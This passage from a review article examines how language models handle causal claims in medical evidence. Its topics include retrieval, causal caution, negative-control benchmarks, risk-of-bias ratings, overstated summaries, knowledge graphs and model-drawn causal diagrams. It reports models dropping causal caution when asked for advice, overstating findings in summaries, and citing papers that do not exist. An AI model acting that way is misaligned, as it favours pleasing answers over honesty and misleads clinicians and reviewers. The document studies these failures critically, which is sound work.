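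This comparison is observational, because nobody assigned the agents to read the review. A question with an easily found review might also be easier to answer. Gumus partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question, which removes differences between questions as a confounder. On the 42 questions where agents read the review in some attempts but not in others, the attempts in which they read it scored 0.32 higher on average. A language model graded the answers against criteria that Gumus drafted, and physicians have not yet checked the grades or the criteria.

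When Gumus hid the review and limited the search to papers published before the reviewers' search, average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57. Part of the drop occurred because agents kept searching until they ran out of steps, leaving 43 of 160 attempts without an answer. Doubling the number of steps raised two agents' scores by about 0.29 on the questions where agents had run out. Some points may also have been impossible to earn because the scoring criteria required the hidden review's own pooled estimate and certainty rating.

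Retrieval can therefore be enough for a correct causal answer if someone has already appraised the studies and the agent finds that appraisal. The justification then comes from the reviewers. This is a good way to answer a settled question, but it doesn't help with one that nobody has reviewed, and it can fail when a review is out of date. In one of Gumus's cases, Qwen 3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its database record as superseded by newer reviews. The model did not look for them and reported low-certainty evidence, whereas the current review has high-certainty evidence of no difference.

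### What retrieval does improve

Retrieval gives a model information that it never learned or cannot recall reliably. In Ha and colleagues' study, all seven models wrote better conclusions with the right abstracts than from memory. Gemma 27B's score rose from 1.77 to 2.58 out of 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.90 to 3.16. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system built on GPT-4o mini scored about 0.68 with retrieval and 0.29 without it on a measure of how well answers addressed the question.

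Following the documents closely helps only if the documents are right. Ha and colleagues also reversed the findings in every abstract, and all the models' scores fell to around 1, with none of the models rejecting the false evidence. A human reviewer given only falsified abstracts might well be misled too, but one who knew the field would probably become suspicious.

Kim and colleagues give the most detailed account of where retrieval helps and where it fails. Eighteen medical experts evaluated two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 questions, making 80,482 judgements in all. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and 31% of questions had no relevant passage among them. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct from 68% to 62%. But answers were more likely to include a required fact when the search found it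 and the model cited it. GPT-4o included 66.8% of such facts, up from 63.7% without retrieval, and Llama included 57.1%, up from 51.9%.

Stronger models gained less from retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5 points. Better queries and the relevance filter recovered most of the loss but still left it a point below its score without retrieval. With the same improvements, retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 5 points. A strong model has already learned much of what is in textbooks and published cases, so retrieving them adds little, and irrelevant passages can still lower its accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that retrieval should matter more for new guidelines, local hospital protocols and a patient's own records, which benchmarks like theirs rarely include.

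Specialised products can do better than general search. Jung and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant that many US clinicians use, with the Cochrane reviews available. It scored 0.52, compared with 0.38 for Google's AI Overview, but half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review.

Retrieval also lets a reader check an answer against its sources, if the citations are sound. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that Kim and colleagues' two models cited were relevant. Zhao and colleagues found that only 41 of the 157 health-care studies checked whether the answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by members of the same group, covered 67 medical and nursing systems. Only 26 explicitly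 supported reasoning, and most of those relied on associations in data, without a causal model.

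## Knowing when to withhold a causal conclusion

Even the right studies sometimes do not show whether a treatment works, and a reviewer then has to say so. The models that answered MedEvidence's questions tended not to. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses the term *causal caution* for declining to make a causal claim that the evidence cannot support. By this definition, a cautious answer states that the evidence is insufficient, gives a specific reason, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group, and suggests what further evidence would help.

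### Caution, reasoning, uncertainty and refusal

Suppose a memory clinic's records show that memory stayed stable for a year in 51% of patients who exercised and 39% of those who did not. The clinic asks a model whether an exercise class would slow memory loss. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Type |
|---|---|
| "Yes. It would keep memory stable in another 12% of patients." | Unsupported causal claim |
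| "It might, but every patient is different." | General uncertainty |
| "I can't give medical advice." | Refusal |
| "You can't tell from these figures. Patients with milder dementia may find it easier to exercise, so compare patients of similar severity." | Causal caution |

The reply that every patient is different would fit almost any medical question, so the clinic learns nothing about these records from it. The refusal is no more useful. Only the last reply identifies the problem and a way to reduce it.

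Now suppose the clinic also reports the figures by severity. As in the earlier retrieval example, which had the same overall rates, exercise makes no difference within either severity group. The exercisers did better only because more of them had mild dementia. A model that adjusts for severity will find no effect of exercise. Making this adjustment is causal reasoning, but a model that does it perfectly could still have answered "Yes" when the severity figures were missing.

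Conversely, a model that has learned to output "correlation is not causation" would pass the first test but might fail the calculation. It might also wrongly give that warning about a large, well-run randomised trial. A good test of caution therefore includes cases where the evidence justifies a causal conclusion.

Someone who withholds a causal claim can still give advice. The clinic could reasonably start a class for its other benefits while admitting that nobody knows whether it slows memory loss.

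### The same models in academic and advisory settings

In May 2026, Okumura tested four models on six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, report-writing time at a consulting firm fell by 40% after the firm introduced AI tools, but other changes in how the firm worked could have contributed. Each scenario had an academic version, which asked whether the data showed a causal effect, and an advisory version, which asked for help with a management decision. Each model answered each version ten times, giving 480 answers.

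Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it treated the correlation as causal and 1 if it expressed only a vague reservation. It got 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, and 3 if it accurately described the limits, for example by explaining the need for a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 or more as keeping caution, and agreed with the judge on 90% of a sample of 50 answers.

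In a second experiment, Okumura collected new advisory answers and followed each with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Share of answers that kept caution | Academic | Advisory | New advisory answers | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
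| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura's abstract gives the range after reconsideration as 71.4% to 100%, but 71.4% is the share of Gemini's initially incautious answers that became cautious. Of all Gemini's answers, 73.3% were cautious after reconsideration.

According to Okumura, a request for advice makes models favour helpfulness over honesty about the evidence. A simpler explanation is possible, because most of the advisory prompts gave the model no correlation to be cautious about. The main text describes the two versions as statistically identical, but according to the appendix, five of the six advisory prompts left out the statistics. One said only that the company wanted to adopt AI agents and asked where to start. Each answer came from a new session, so the model could not have seen the statistics in an earlier prompt.

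The sixth advisory prompt repeated the 40% figure and asked how to judge it. Models remained cautious in 34 of 40 answers to that prompt, including all 30 from the Claude models and GPT-5.5, but in only 1 of 200 answers to the other five. The lack of statistics in those five prompts could account for much of the difference. Okumura emphasises the wording, which could also account for much of it, because only the sixth prompt asked for a judgement instead of a plan or a persuasive case. Including the figures in all six prompts would help separate the two explanations.

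Still, because the rate is near zero, someone who asks a model to help sell a proposal shouldn't expect it to point out that the proposal's main premise is unproven.

The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the request to reconsider mentions causal relationships, which gives the model a hint about what to look for. Okumura did not try a neutral request such as "please think about it again". Caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so a model that added a warning about confounders to every answer would have scored 100%.

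All the scenarios are about business and all the prompts were in Japanese, so applying the results to medicine is an inference. A medical version might give a model the same cohort study in two prompts, one asking whether the study shows that exercise slows memory loss and the other asking for a guideline paragraph recommending exercise. Models might be more cautious about health than about office software, or the confident tone of published guidelines might make them less cautious.

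### Negative controls in CausalNHANES

A model can also fail by asserting a cause where none exists. *CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026), a preprint from August, tested for this with negative controls, which are questions whose correct answer is that there is no causal relationship. Its benchmark uses data from NHANES, a large US survey of health and nutrition. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the much older GPT-4o, on 80 scenarios each. Sixty were main tasks, such as drawing a causal diagram or reasoning about a counterfactual, and 20 were negative controls.

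Every model failed at least one negative control. One failure was enough for disqualification, so the main leaderboard had no entries.

This criterion is very strict. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each negative control right, its chance of passing all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A model that answers each negative control correctly 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, if its errors are independent. The headline result, that all nine models failed at least once, would be the same whether 9 of their 180 answers were wrong or all 180 were. The abstract gives no failure rate per item. If the models all had the same failure rate and made independent errors, a rate of about 12% would give an even chance that all nine would fail at least once. But models often make the same mistakes, and a single badly worded question could have made all nine fail.

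A strict standard is defensible because one false causal claim in a review can lead to a harmful treatment decision. But 20 questions are too few to show that a model meets such a standard. A model that passed all 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The results don't establish Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack genuine causal reasoning and rely on patterns in epidemiological vocabulary. ERNIE-4.5 and Doubao narrowly missed the benchmark's second-highest tier, which required few violations of causal logic, because they made false causal claims on negative controls. A model that reasons well but infers causation too readily would produce the same results. Kimi-K2.6, with a violation rate of 49%, seems to have a wider problem. Failure rates for each item and human epidemiologists' scores on the same questions would help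 test the conclusion.

Negative controls also differ from Okumura's scenarios, in which the evidence could not settle the question. A negative control requires the answer "there is no causal relationship", which is itself a causal conclusion. Survey data collected at one point in time seldom justify that conclusion, so a model usually needs outside knowledge to reach it. When that knowledge is missing too, the cautious answer is that the question cannot be settled.

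### Applying risk-of-bias tools

In a systematic review, caution has to be selective, because reviewers need to say which studies deserve doubt and why. Risk-of-bias tools turn this into a series of set questions. Researchers usually measure how well a model's ratings match those of human reviewers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

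Kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree. If each rates 80% of trials low risk and the rest high risk, they would agree on 68% by chance, so actual agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only 0.19.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 in spring 2025. The models rated 100 trials with RoB 1, the older Cochrane tool, and another 100 with RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi et al., 2026) compared o3's RoB 2 ratings of 50 trials with those of the original review authors and those of a new panel that had not seen the review authors' ratings.

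ROBINS-I, the equivalent tool for observational studies, includes questions about confounding. Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT models apply it to 171 studies, using only ratings that two human teams had agreed on.

| Study | Tool | Agreement between models and humans | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 1 | κ 0.27–0.39 | – |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | κ 0.06–0.13 | κ 0.15–0.20, typical of trained reviewers |
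| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | κ 0.23 with the panel, 0.14 with the review authors | κ 0.36 between panel and authors |
| Wang, Murad and Rajjo | ROBINS-I | 40% of overall ratings for Gemini, 23% for GPT | Complete, by selection |

The low RoB 2 figures partly reflect disagreement among human reviewers. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers reassessed 46 trials, and their ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's. A model can't agree closely with two sets of reviewers who disagree with each other. This explanation does not apply to the ROBINS-I study, which left out ratings where the human teams disagreed.

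The ROBINS-I results again show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Claude gave the same rating on a second run 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain, but matched the human reviewers on only 14% to 69% of ratings.

In the RoB 2 studies, most of the models were too critical. Three of the four that Nyrhi and colleagues tested flagged at least 94% of the trials that human reviewers had concerns about, but they did so by flagging most trials. Humans had given a high-risk rating to between 31% and 50% of the trials that a model rated high risk. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified only 5% of the high-risk trials.

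Gandhi and colleagues found the same severity in o3, which rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for their panel and 12% for the original review authors. The review authors may have been too lenient, since the panel was also stricter than they were. But o3 often disagreed with the panel about which trials were high risk. It flagged 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials and 12 of the other 39.

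Missing documents explain little of the models' low agreement with human raters. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, the models found trials' registration numbers but failed to fetch the public protocols, then marked trials down for possible selective reporting. When the researchers replaced the models' selective-reporting ratings with the human ones, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05, while DeepSeek V3's rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

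*Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* reports results that look better, using a newer tool. Four models scored between 0.46 and 0.69 on Gwet's AC2, which measures agreement and is less sensitive than kappa to uneven categories. But those scores are for six separate items, and raters tend to agree more on single items than on a final verdict. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, AC2 across o3 and the two human groups was 0.64 to 0.79 for individual domains and 0.30 overall.

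Both RoB 2 studies tested models from spring 2025, and current models may do better. The tested models were useful at most as second assessors under human supervision, which is roughly the role both research groups recommend.

### Overstated findings in summaries

Models that judge studies too harshly on a risk-of-bias form can still overstate the findings in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions that went beyond the original in one of three ways: dropping a limit on who the finding applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

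Among 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how often their summaries had one, both when the request for a summary was simple and when it stressed accuracy.

| Model | Simple request | Request stressing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full medical articles written by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries written by people for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

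Some of these changes turn an association into a causal claim. One abstract reported that, among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

Other changes do not add a causal claim. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery, and Peters and Chin-Yee count that change too. The percentages in the table therefore cover all broad wording, and the rate of false causal claims must be lower.

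Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study that used language models to check 194,631 articles for causal language. The articles covered cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time and so rarely show what caused what. On average, 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. When five models each summarised 100 articles, they sometimes removed hedges or added causal claims to strictly associational findings.

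A model can overstate a finding by changing what the source says or by faithfully repeating a source that already overstates it. Medical researchers call it *spin* when a paper presents its results more favourably than they deserve, for example by claiming causation that the study design cannot support. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested 22 models on partly synthetic trial abstracts and found that they estimated a larger treatment benefit when the abstract contained spin. Checking a summary against its abstract would catch changes to the source but miss spin, which a reader can detect only by looking at the study's methods.

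The study of cross-sectional articles also included an experiment with 1,105 people, who were less likely to take an abstract as causal evidence if it named the method or used associational wording. A review team could therefore have the model state each study's design next to its finding.

### Ability or expression

Better prompts may be enough if models can identify weak causal claims but don't flag them, but prompts will not help much if models can't identify those claims in the first place.

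In Okumura's second experiment, the models named confounders and reverse causation as soon as someone mentioned causal relationships, so they must already have known about them. This suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't express it until prompted. The risk-of-bias studies suggest that the models have limited ability to identify flaws, because they often picked the wrong trials even when using tools with direct questions about flaws in each domain.

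Both can be true, because caution depends on how readily a model expresses doubt and on how well it separates weak evidence from strong. Changing the wording can affect the first without improving the second. Suppose a reviewer asks a model to reconsider 100 draft claims, 40 of which lack support. If the model withdraws 38 of the unsupported claims, its rate of caution is 95%, similar to the rates in Okumura's experiment. But if it also withdraws 45 of the 60 sound claims, more than half of its 83 withdrawals are mistakes.

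Okumura suggests having one agent write the recommendation and another check its causal claims, so that the checker is under no pressure to support the recommendation. This is a sensible remedy for a problem of expression, but Okumura has not tested it. A checker as severe as o3 was with RoB 2 would give human reviewers many false alarms. Before relying on a checker, a review team could run it on both well-supported and badly confounded findings and record how often it objects to each.

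If the problem is one of ability, the model needs something more, such as further training, the trial's protocol, or a list of relevant confounders. For a question about exercise and memory, that list would start with the severity of dementia. A general instruction to think about causes leaves the model to identify the confounders itself.

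## Knowledge graphs, causal chains and causal diagrams

A causal diagram would give a model a list of confounders, which the model has to work out itself if it gets only a general instruction. But researchers use the term "causal graph" for at least four different things, some of which don't include such a list. Statins are a good test case because they lower LDL cholesterol and the evidence that they prevent heart attacks is strong. If a graph leads to the wrong conclusion about them, the problem is probably in the graph.

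### Four kinds of causal graph

A knowledge graph is a database of labeled links between entities. It might link the statin atorvastatin to high cholesterol with the label "treats" and to muscle pain with the label "associated with". A causal-chain graph contains only cause-and-effect statements that a person or program has found in text, such as statin → lower LDL → fewer heart attacks. A causal diagram shows every direct causal link among a chosen set of variables, and the set must include any common causes of those variables. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable.

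| | An arrow means | A missing arrow means | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Someone recorded a link of this type | Nobody recorded one | None by calculation; users can only look up recorded claims |
| Causal-chain graph | A text states that one thing causes another | No text in the collection states it | None by calculation; users can look up claimed effects |
| Causal diagram | One variable directly affects another | There is no direct effect | Intervention, with suitable data; usually only a range for a counterfactual about one patient |
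| Structural causal model | The cause appears in the effect's equation | It does not appear there | Association, intervention and counterfactual |

A simple causal diagram for statins might have these arrows:

- LDL before treatment → statin
- LDL before treatment → LDL after treatment
- statin → LDL after treatment → heart attack
- smoking → statin
- smoking → heart attack

LDL and smoking have arrows to "statin" because doctors prescribe the drug to people at high risk. Leaving out a direct arrow from "statin" to "heart attack" means assuming that statins work only by lowering LDL. Anyone who thinks they also help by reducing inflammation would have to add that arrow.

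Data can contradict a causal diagram. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that a diagram implies some variables will be independent once the analyst controls for others. In the statin diagram, people who smoke the same amount and have the same LDL before and after treatment should have the same rate of heart attacks whether or not they take a statin. But different diagrams can imply the same independences, so a diagram that fits the data may still be wrong.

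The diagram also cannot show what one patient's LDL would have been without the drug. Calculating that value requires a structural causal model, with an equation for LDL like the earlier one for the smoker's HbA1c.

### What the statin chain leaves out

The chain from statins through lower LDL to fewer heart attacks correctly describes the main way the drugs work, but it doesn't show what leads people to take them. A program that searched the chain for confounders would find none, because no arrow leads to "statin", and would compare users with non-users without adjusting for anything. Since users tend to be at higher risk, they could have more heart attacks than non-users even though the drug prevents some. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

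The causal diagram shows that an analyst should adjust for smoking and for LDL before treatment, but not for LDL after treatment, which is a mediator. The chain includes LDL only once, as a mediator, so even a reader who knows that LDL influences prescribing cannot tell from the chain whether to adjust for it.

Mining more papers may not fill the gap. Trials assign the drug at random, so there is little reason to discuss prescribing in their reports. If the program found a sentence saying that high LDL leads to statin treatment, adding that link would create a cycle, LDL → statin → LDL. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) reports that cycles became more common when researchers merged several graphs into one.

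The people who make treatment decisions may be a better source for identifying confounders. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes finding two patients who match on every recorded variable but received different treatments, and asking the people who chose those treatments why. The reason must be something outside the records, such as frailty. If it also affects the outcome, it is a confounder missing from the data set.

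### Two true statements and a false third

Even when A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C.

Torcetrapib lowered LDL, and lowering LDL generally prevents heart attacks. Yet in a large trial that its maker stopped in 2006, patients who took the drug had more cardiovascular events and more deaths than the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, an effect that a causal chain running through LDL would omit.

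A causal chain can break even when a drug has no side effects. Suppose half of patients are in group A and half are in group B, and a new drug affects them as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in LDL on the drug (mg/dL) | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Heart attacks prevented per 100 people if LDL falls by 40 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Heart attacks prevented per 100 people by the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

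A drug could lower LDL on average, and lowering LDL could prevent heart attacks on average, yet the drug would prevent none if the people whose LDL it lowers are not the people who benefit from lower LDL. Two studies could each report one of these averages correctly, and a program that combined the two findings would wrongly conclude that the drug prevents heart attacks.

The inference is safe if the drug affects heart attacks only through LDL and each step has the same effect in everyone, at every level of LDL. A causal-chain graph cannot record whether these conditions hold. Joined chains are still a reasonable source of hypotheses to test.

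### Graphs mined from the medical literature

SemMedDB is a knowledge graph that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) built from the titles and abstracts of medical papers. According to NLM's *SemMedDB Database Download* page, the final release contains 130 million statements from 37 million citations, up to May 2024. NLM stopped maintaining the database at the end of that year, so it is missing more than two years of recent research.

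A rule-based program called SemRep extracted the statements. It reads one sentence at a time, matches the terms to a medical vocabulary and looks for a word that relates them (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*). From a sentence in which MRI revealed a lacunar infarction, a kind of small stroke, it produces the statement "MRI diagnoses lacunar infarction". Its relations include "treats", "causes", "predisposes" and "associated with", so only some of the links are causal.

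Under the more lenient count in the main test, 69% of SemRep's statements were correct, and it found 42% of the statements that human annotators had marked. Misidentified terms were the largest source of errors. For example, the developers had to stop the program from reading the word "best" as the name of an eye disease. In a separate test on causal links between chemicals and diseases, 90% of its statements were correct, but it found only 24% of the links.

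To identify a confounder, a program needs two correct arrows, one to the treatment and one to the outcome. If 69% of arrows were correct and the errors were independent, both would be correct only 48% of the time. Arrows that many papers support should be more reliable.

*CausalKnowledgeTrace* (Upadhayaya, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used SemMedDB to find confounders for the effect of high blood pressure on Alzheimer's disease. Its largest graph had 866 variables, 1,442 arrows and 606 cycles. The program identified 39 confounders, 11 mediators and 3 colliders from this graph.

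Inflammation and ischaemia (reduced blood supply) are on both the list of confounders and the list of mediators. Analysts usually adjust for confounders but not for mediators, so the two lists conflict on whether to adjust for them. A variable can't be both in a causal diagram, because inflammation → high blood pressure → inflammation is a cycle, which these diagrams don't allow. Both arrows could be real at different times. For example, inflammation at 40 may raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure at 60 may cause more inflammation. SemMedDB statements don't include that timing.

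Some arrows come from studies that found no effect. SemRep searches for 354 negating phrases, such as "no evidence", but only close to the term they might negate. Upadhayaya and colleagues describe an arrow from glucose to insulin that came from a study in which insulin release was unaffected. Glucose does trigger insulin release, so a reader would probably accept the arrow without noticing that the cited paper doesn't support it.

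These errors can spread because larger graphs import SemMedDB's statements. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* documents one such import and describes the statements as suitable for generating hypotheses, which is a sensible limit on their use.

### How graphs store studies that disagree

Every SemMedDB statement comes with its paper's identifier and the original sentence, so a reader can check it. But NLM's *SemMedDB Database Details* lists no field for study design, number of participants or size of effect. A cohort study of 200 people and a trial of 20,000 can therefore produce the same kind of record. When studies disagree, the database keeps both statements, and a program that counts them will favour the claim that appears in more abstracts.

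In *Causal Graph Discovery with Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) settle disagreements between passages by a vote. A language model reads each retrieved passage about two variables. A passage scores +1 if it reports a direct association and −1 if it suggests independence. The program connects the variables if the total is above zero and at least three passages scored +1 or −1. Three passages from weak cohort studies would outvote one from a large trial.

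The same rule makes missing arrows ambiguous. If only two passages discuss a pair of variables, the program leaves the pair unconnected, just as it would if ten studies had found no relationship. Anyone turning a literature-mined graph into a causal diagram has to decide whether each missing arrow reflects evidence of no direct effect or a lack of research.

A graph can also keep conflicting claims apart. *Democritus* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a system that records whether a cause increases or decreases its effect, over what period and in what context. It merges two claims only if these details agree. From two papers on red wine and heart health, the system extracted 300 and 268 claims and matched only two. Papers may also agree because they cite the same research, so even a match can be weak evidence. Mahadevan states that text alone cannot identify the true causal structure.

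Extraction remains a weak point. On 404 general English passages, a restricted version of Mahadevan's system found 81% of the causal ones, but only 44% of the passages it marked as causal were causal. Conflicts between extracted claims can therefore come from extraction errors as well as from disagreement between the studies.

Human curators avoid many such errors by reading the papers and entering statements by hand, with a reference for each. Upadhayaya and colleagues note that curated databases are high-quality but cover less and are updated infrequently. Curation also doesn't guarantee that a link is causal. In the curated Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, the label "marker/mechanism" applies both to chemicals that may cause a disease and to chemicals that only correlate with it.

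### Diagrams drawn by experts

Experts can draw a causal diagram for a specific question, using knowledge that is not in any database. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* used an expert diagram to adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, alcohol and statin use, but not for mediators such as body mass index and blood pressure. The researchers also compared this diagram with one that an algorithm derived from the data. They had to add a rule that nothing in the data could cause a person's age or sex, because without it the algorithm drew arrows that put effects before their causes.

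Experts often give little justification for the causal diagrams they draw. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Only 11 cited published evidence for their arrows, and 50 gave no basis for them. Just three included a collider. In 39 cases, the researchers did not make the adjustments their own diagram required. They often lacked data on a confounder or adjusted for a variable that was not one.

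These figures describe what researchers reported, and some researchers may have had good reasons that they did not write down. Still, the expert diagrams in the studies below are imperfect reference standards, and a model that departs from one is not necessarily wrong.

### Fifteen statin diagrams

In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed for Causal Inference?*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 to draw a diagram for a hypothetical study of statins and cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o drew three diagrams from each of four prompts, and o1 drew three from the simplest prompt.

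Fourteen of the 15 diagrams had no cycles. The other had a two-way arrow between statin use and cholesterol, because high cholesterol leads to a statin prescription and the statin then lowers cholesterol. Including cholesterol twice, before and after treatment, removes the cycle. A model that receives only variable names may be unable to tell whether "cholesterol" refers to the level before or after treatment. GPT-4 received only variable names when it helped draft the initial graph for *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*.

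Aziz and Brookhart judged completeness against the ASCVD risk score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They looked for seven items: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. None of the 15 diagrams included race. Seven included the other six items, and eight included five of them. The abstract says that more than half contained six, but 7 of 15 is slightly less than half.

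The sources were also unreliable. Of the seven runs that cited any, at least four cited a paper that does not exist. In the worst run, 4 of the 10 cited papers were invented.

A prediction score is a questionable standard for a causal diagram, because its variables only have to predict heart disease, whereas a confounder must also affect who gets the drug. In this case predictors and confounders overlap more than usual, since US doctors have used this score to decide who should get a statin. Where doctors use the score, race affects the prescription through it, so leaving race out of the diagram is an error.

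But prescribing also depends on factors that the score omits. Doctors may decide against a statin for a frail patient with a short life expectancy, and people who rarely see a doctor are unlikely to get a prescription. Frailty and access to care could both be confounders, but a diagram that omits both could still get full marks.

Counting items also gives each the same weight. Cholesterol was missing from six diagrams, including all three by o1, although it is the most obvious reason to prescribe a statin. Aziz and Brookhart nevertheless judged that o1 did notably better than GPT-4o on the same prompt, because it consistently gave justifications and sources. Their criteria did not include whether each arrow was correct, so a diagram could contain all seven items but have arrows that led an analyst to adjust for the wrong ones.

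### Telling confounders from other variables

The Coronary Drug Project is a better standard. This trial, which began in the 1960s, tested drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, men who took their pills regularly had a death rate 13.1 percentage points lower than men who did not. A placebo is unlikely to have such an effect, so nearly all of the difference must come from confounding. Adjustment in 1980 reduced the difference only to 9.4 points, but later researchers reduced it to 2.5 with better methods and a better choice of confounders.

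Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 variables, including some that experts had chosen as confounders and others that experts had rejected. They tried asking the models directly whether a variable was a confounder, and also asking separately how it was related to taking the medication and to death.

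With the separate questions, Claude labelled 80–86% of the experts' confounders as confounders, but also 65–74% of the variables the experts had rejected. In a list with 50 variables of each kind, Claude would flag about 42 real confounders and 35 rejected variables, so a reviewer would learn very little from a flag.

The scoring probably makes this result look worse than it was. Huntington-Klein and Murray counted a variable as a confounder even if the model answered that the variable was statistically related to taking the medication or to death but had no causal effect. The answer key is also odd in that it lists cigarette smoking as a confounder but cigarettes per day as a non-confounder.

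Neither problem explains why reordering the answer options changed the classification of 37% of variables for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. All three models are now at least two years old, so the study is mainly useful as a test that researchers could repeat on current models.

Newer models have done well on narrower tasks. In *SurroPilot* (2026), GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano picked exactly the same mediators as human experts in data from one HIV trial, while open models did worse. *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2025) removed a variable from a diagram and had models choose it from a list. GPT-4 got every question right on most of the diagrams, but the wrong options included implausible ones such as "book sales" and "movie rating", and many of the diagrams were widely published and models can partly recite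 them from memory. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still did well on a harder version with a plausible wrong option.

Naming a confounder that nobody has listed is harder. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each suggest three unmeasured confounders for four observational studies. One examined whether polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial pollutants, raise the risk of high blood pressure. Claude suggested how often people eat fish and where the fish comes from. This is a good candidate because fish is a source of PCBs and diet affects blood pressure. Gemini's suggestions included a genetic predisposition to high blood pressure, which affects the outcome but has no obvious effect on exposure to PCBs. A review team could screen such suggestions by asking for one reason why each affects the exposure and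 another why it affects the outcome.

### Too many arrows or too few

A causal diagram requires a decision about every pair of variables, and a model's answers can depend on how researchers ask for them. *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?* (Mathur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, against expert diagrams from obstetrics and children's intensive care. When asked about one pair at a time, some models often said that each variable caused the other. In the obstetrics test, the researchers had to delete 32 of LLaMA's 95 arrows to remove cycles, but only 1 of GPT-4o's 37. When they gave each model the full list of variables and asked for the whole diagram, all six produced diagrams closer to the experts' in both fields.

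This improvement makes sense because an arrow stands for a direct effect, and whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the diagram. The answer to "Does a statin affect heart attacks?" is yes. But if the diagram also includes LDL after treatment, and the whole effect goes through LDL, there should be no arrow straight from the statin to heart attacks. A model cannot determine this without the full list of variables.

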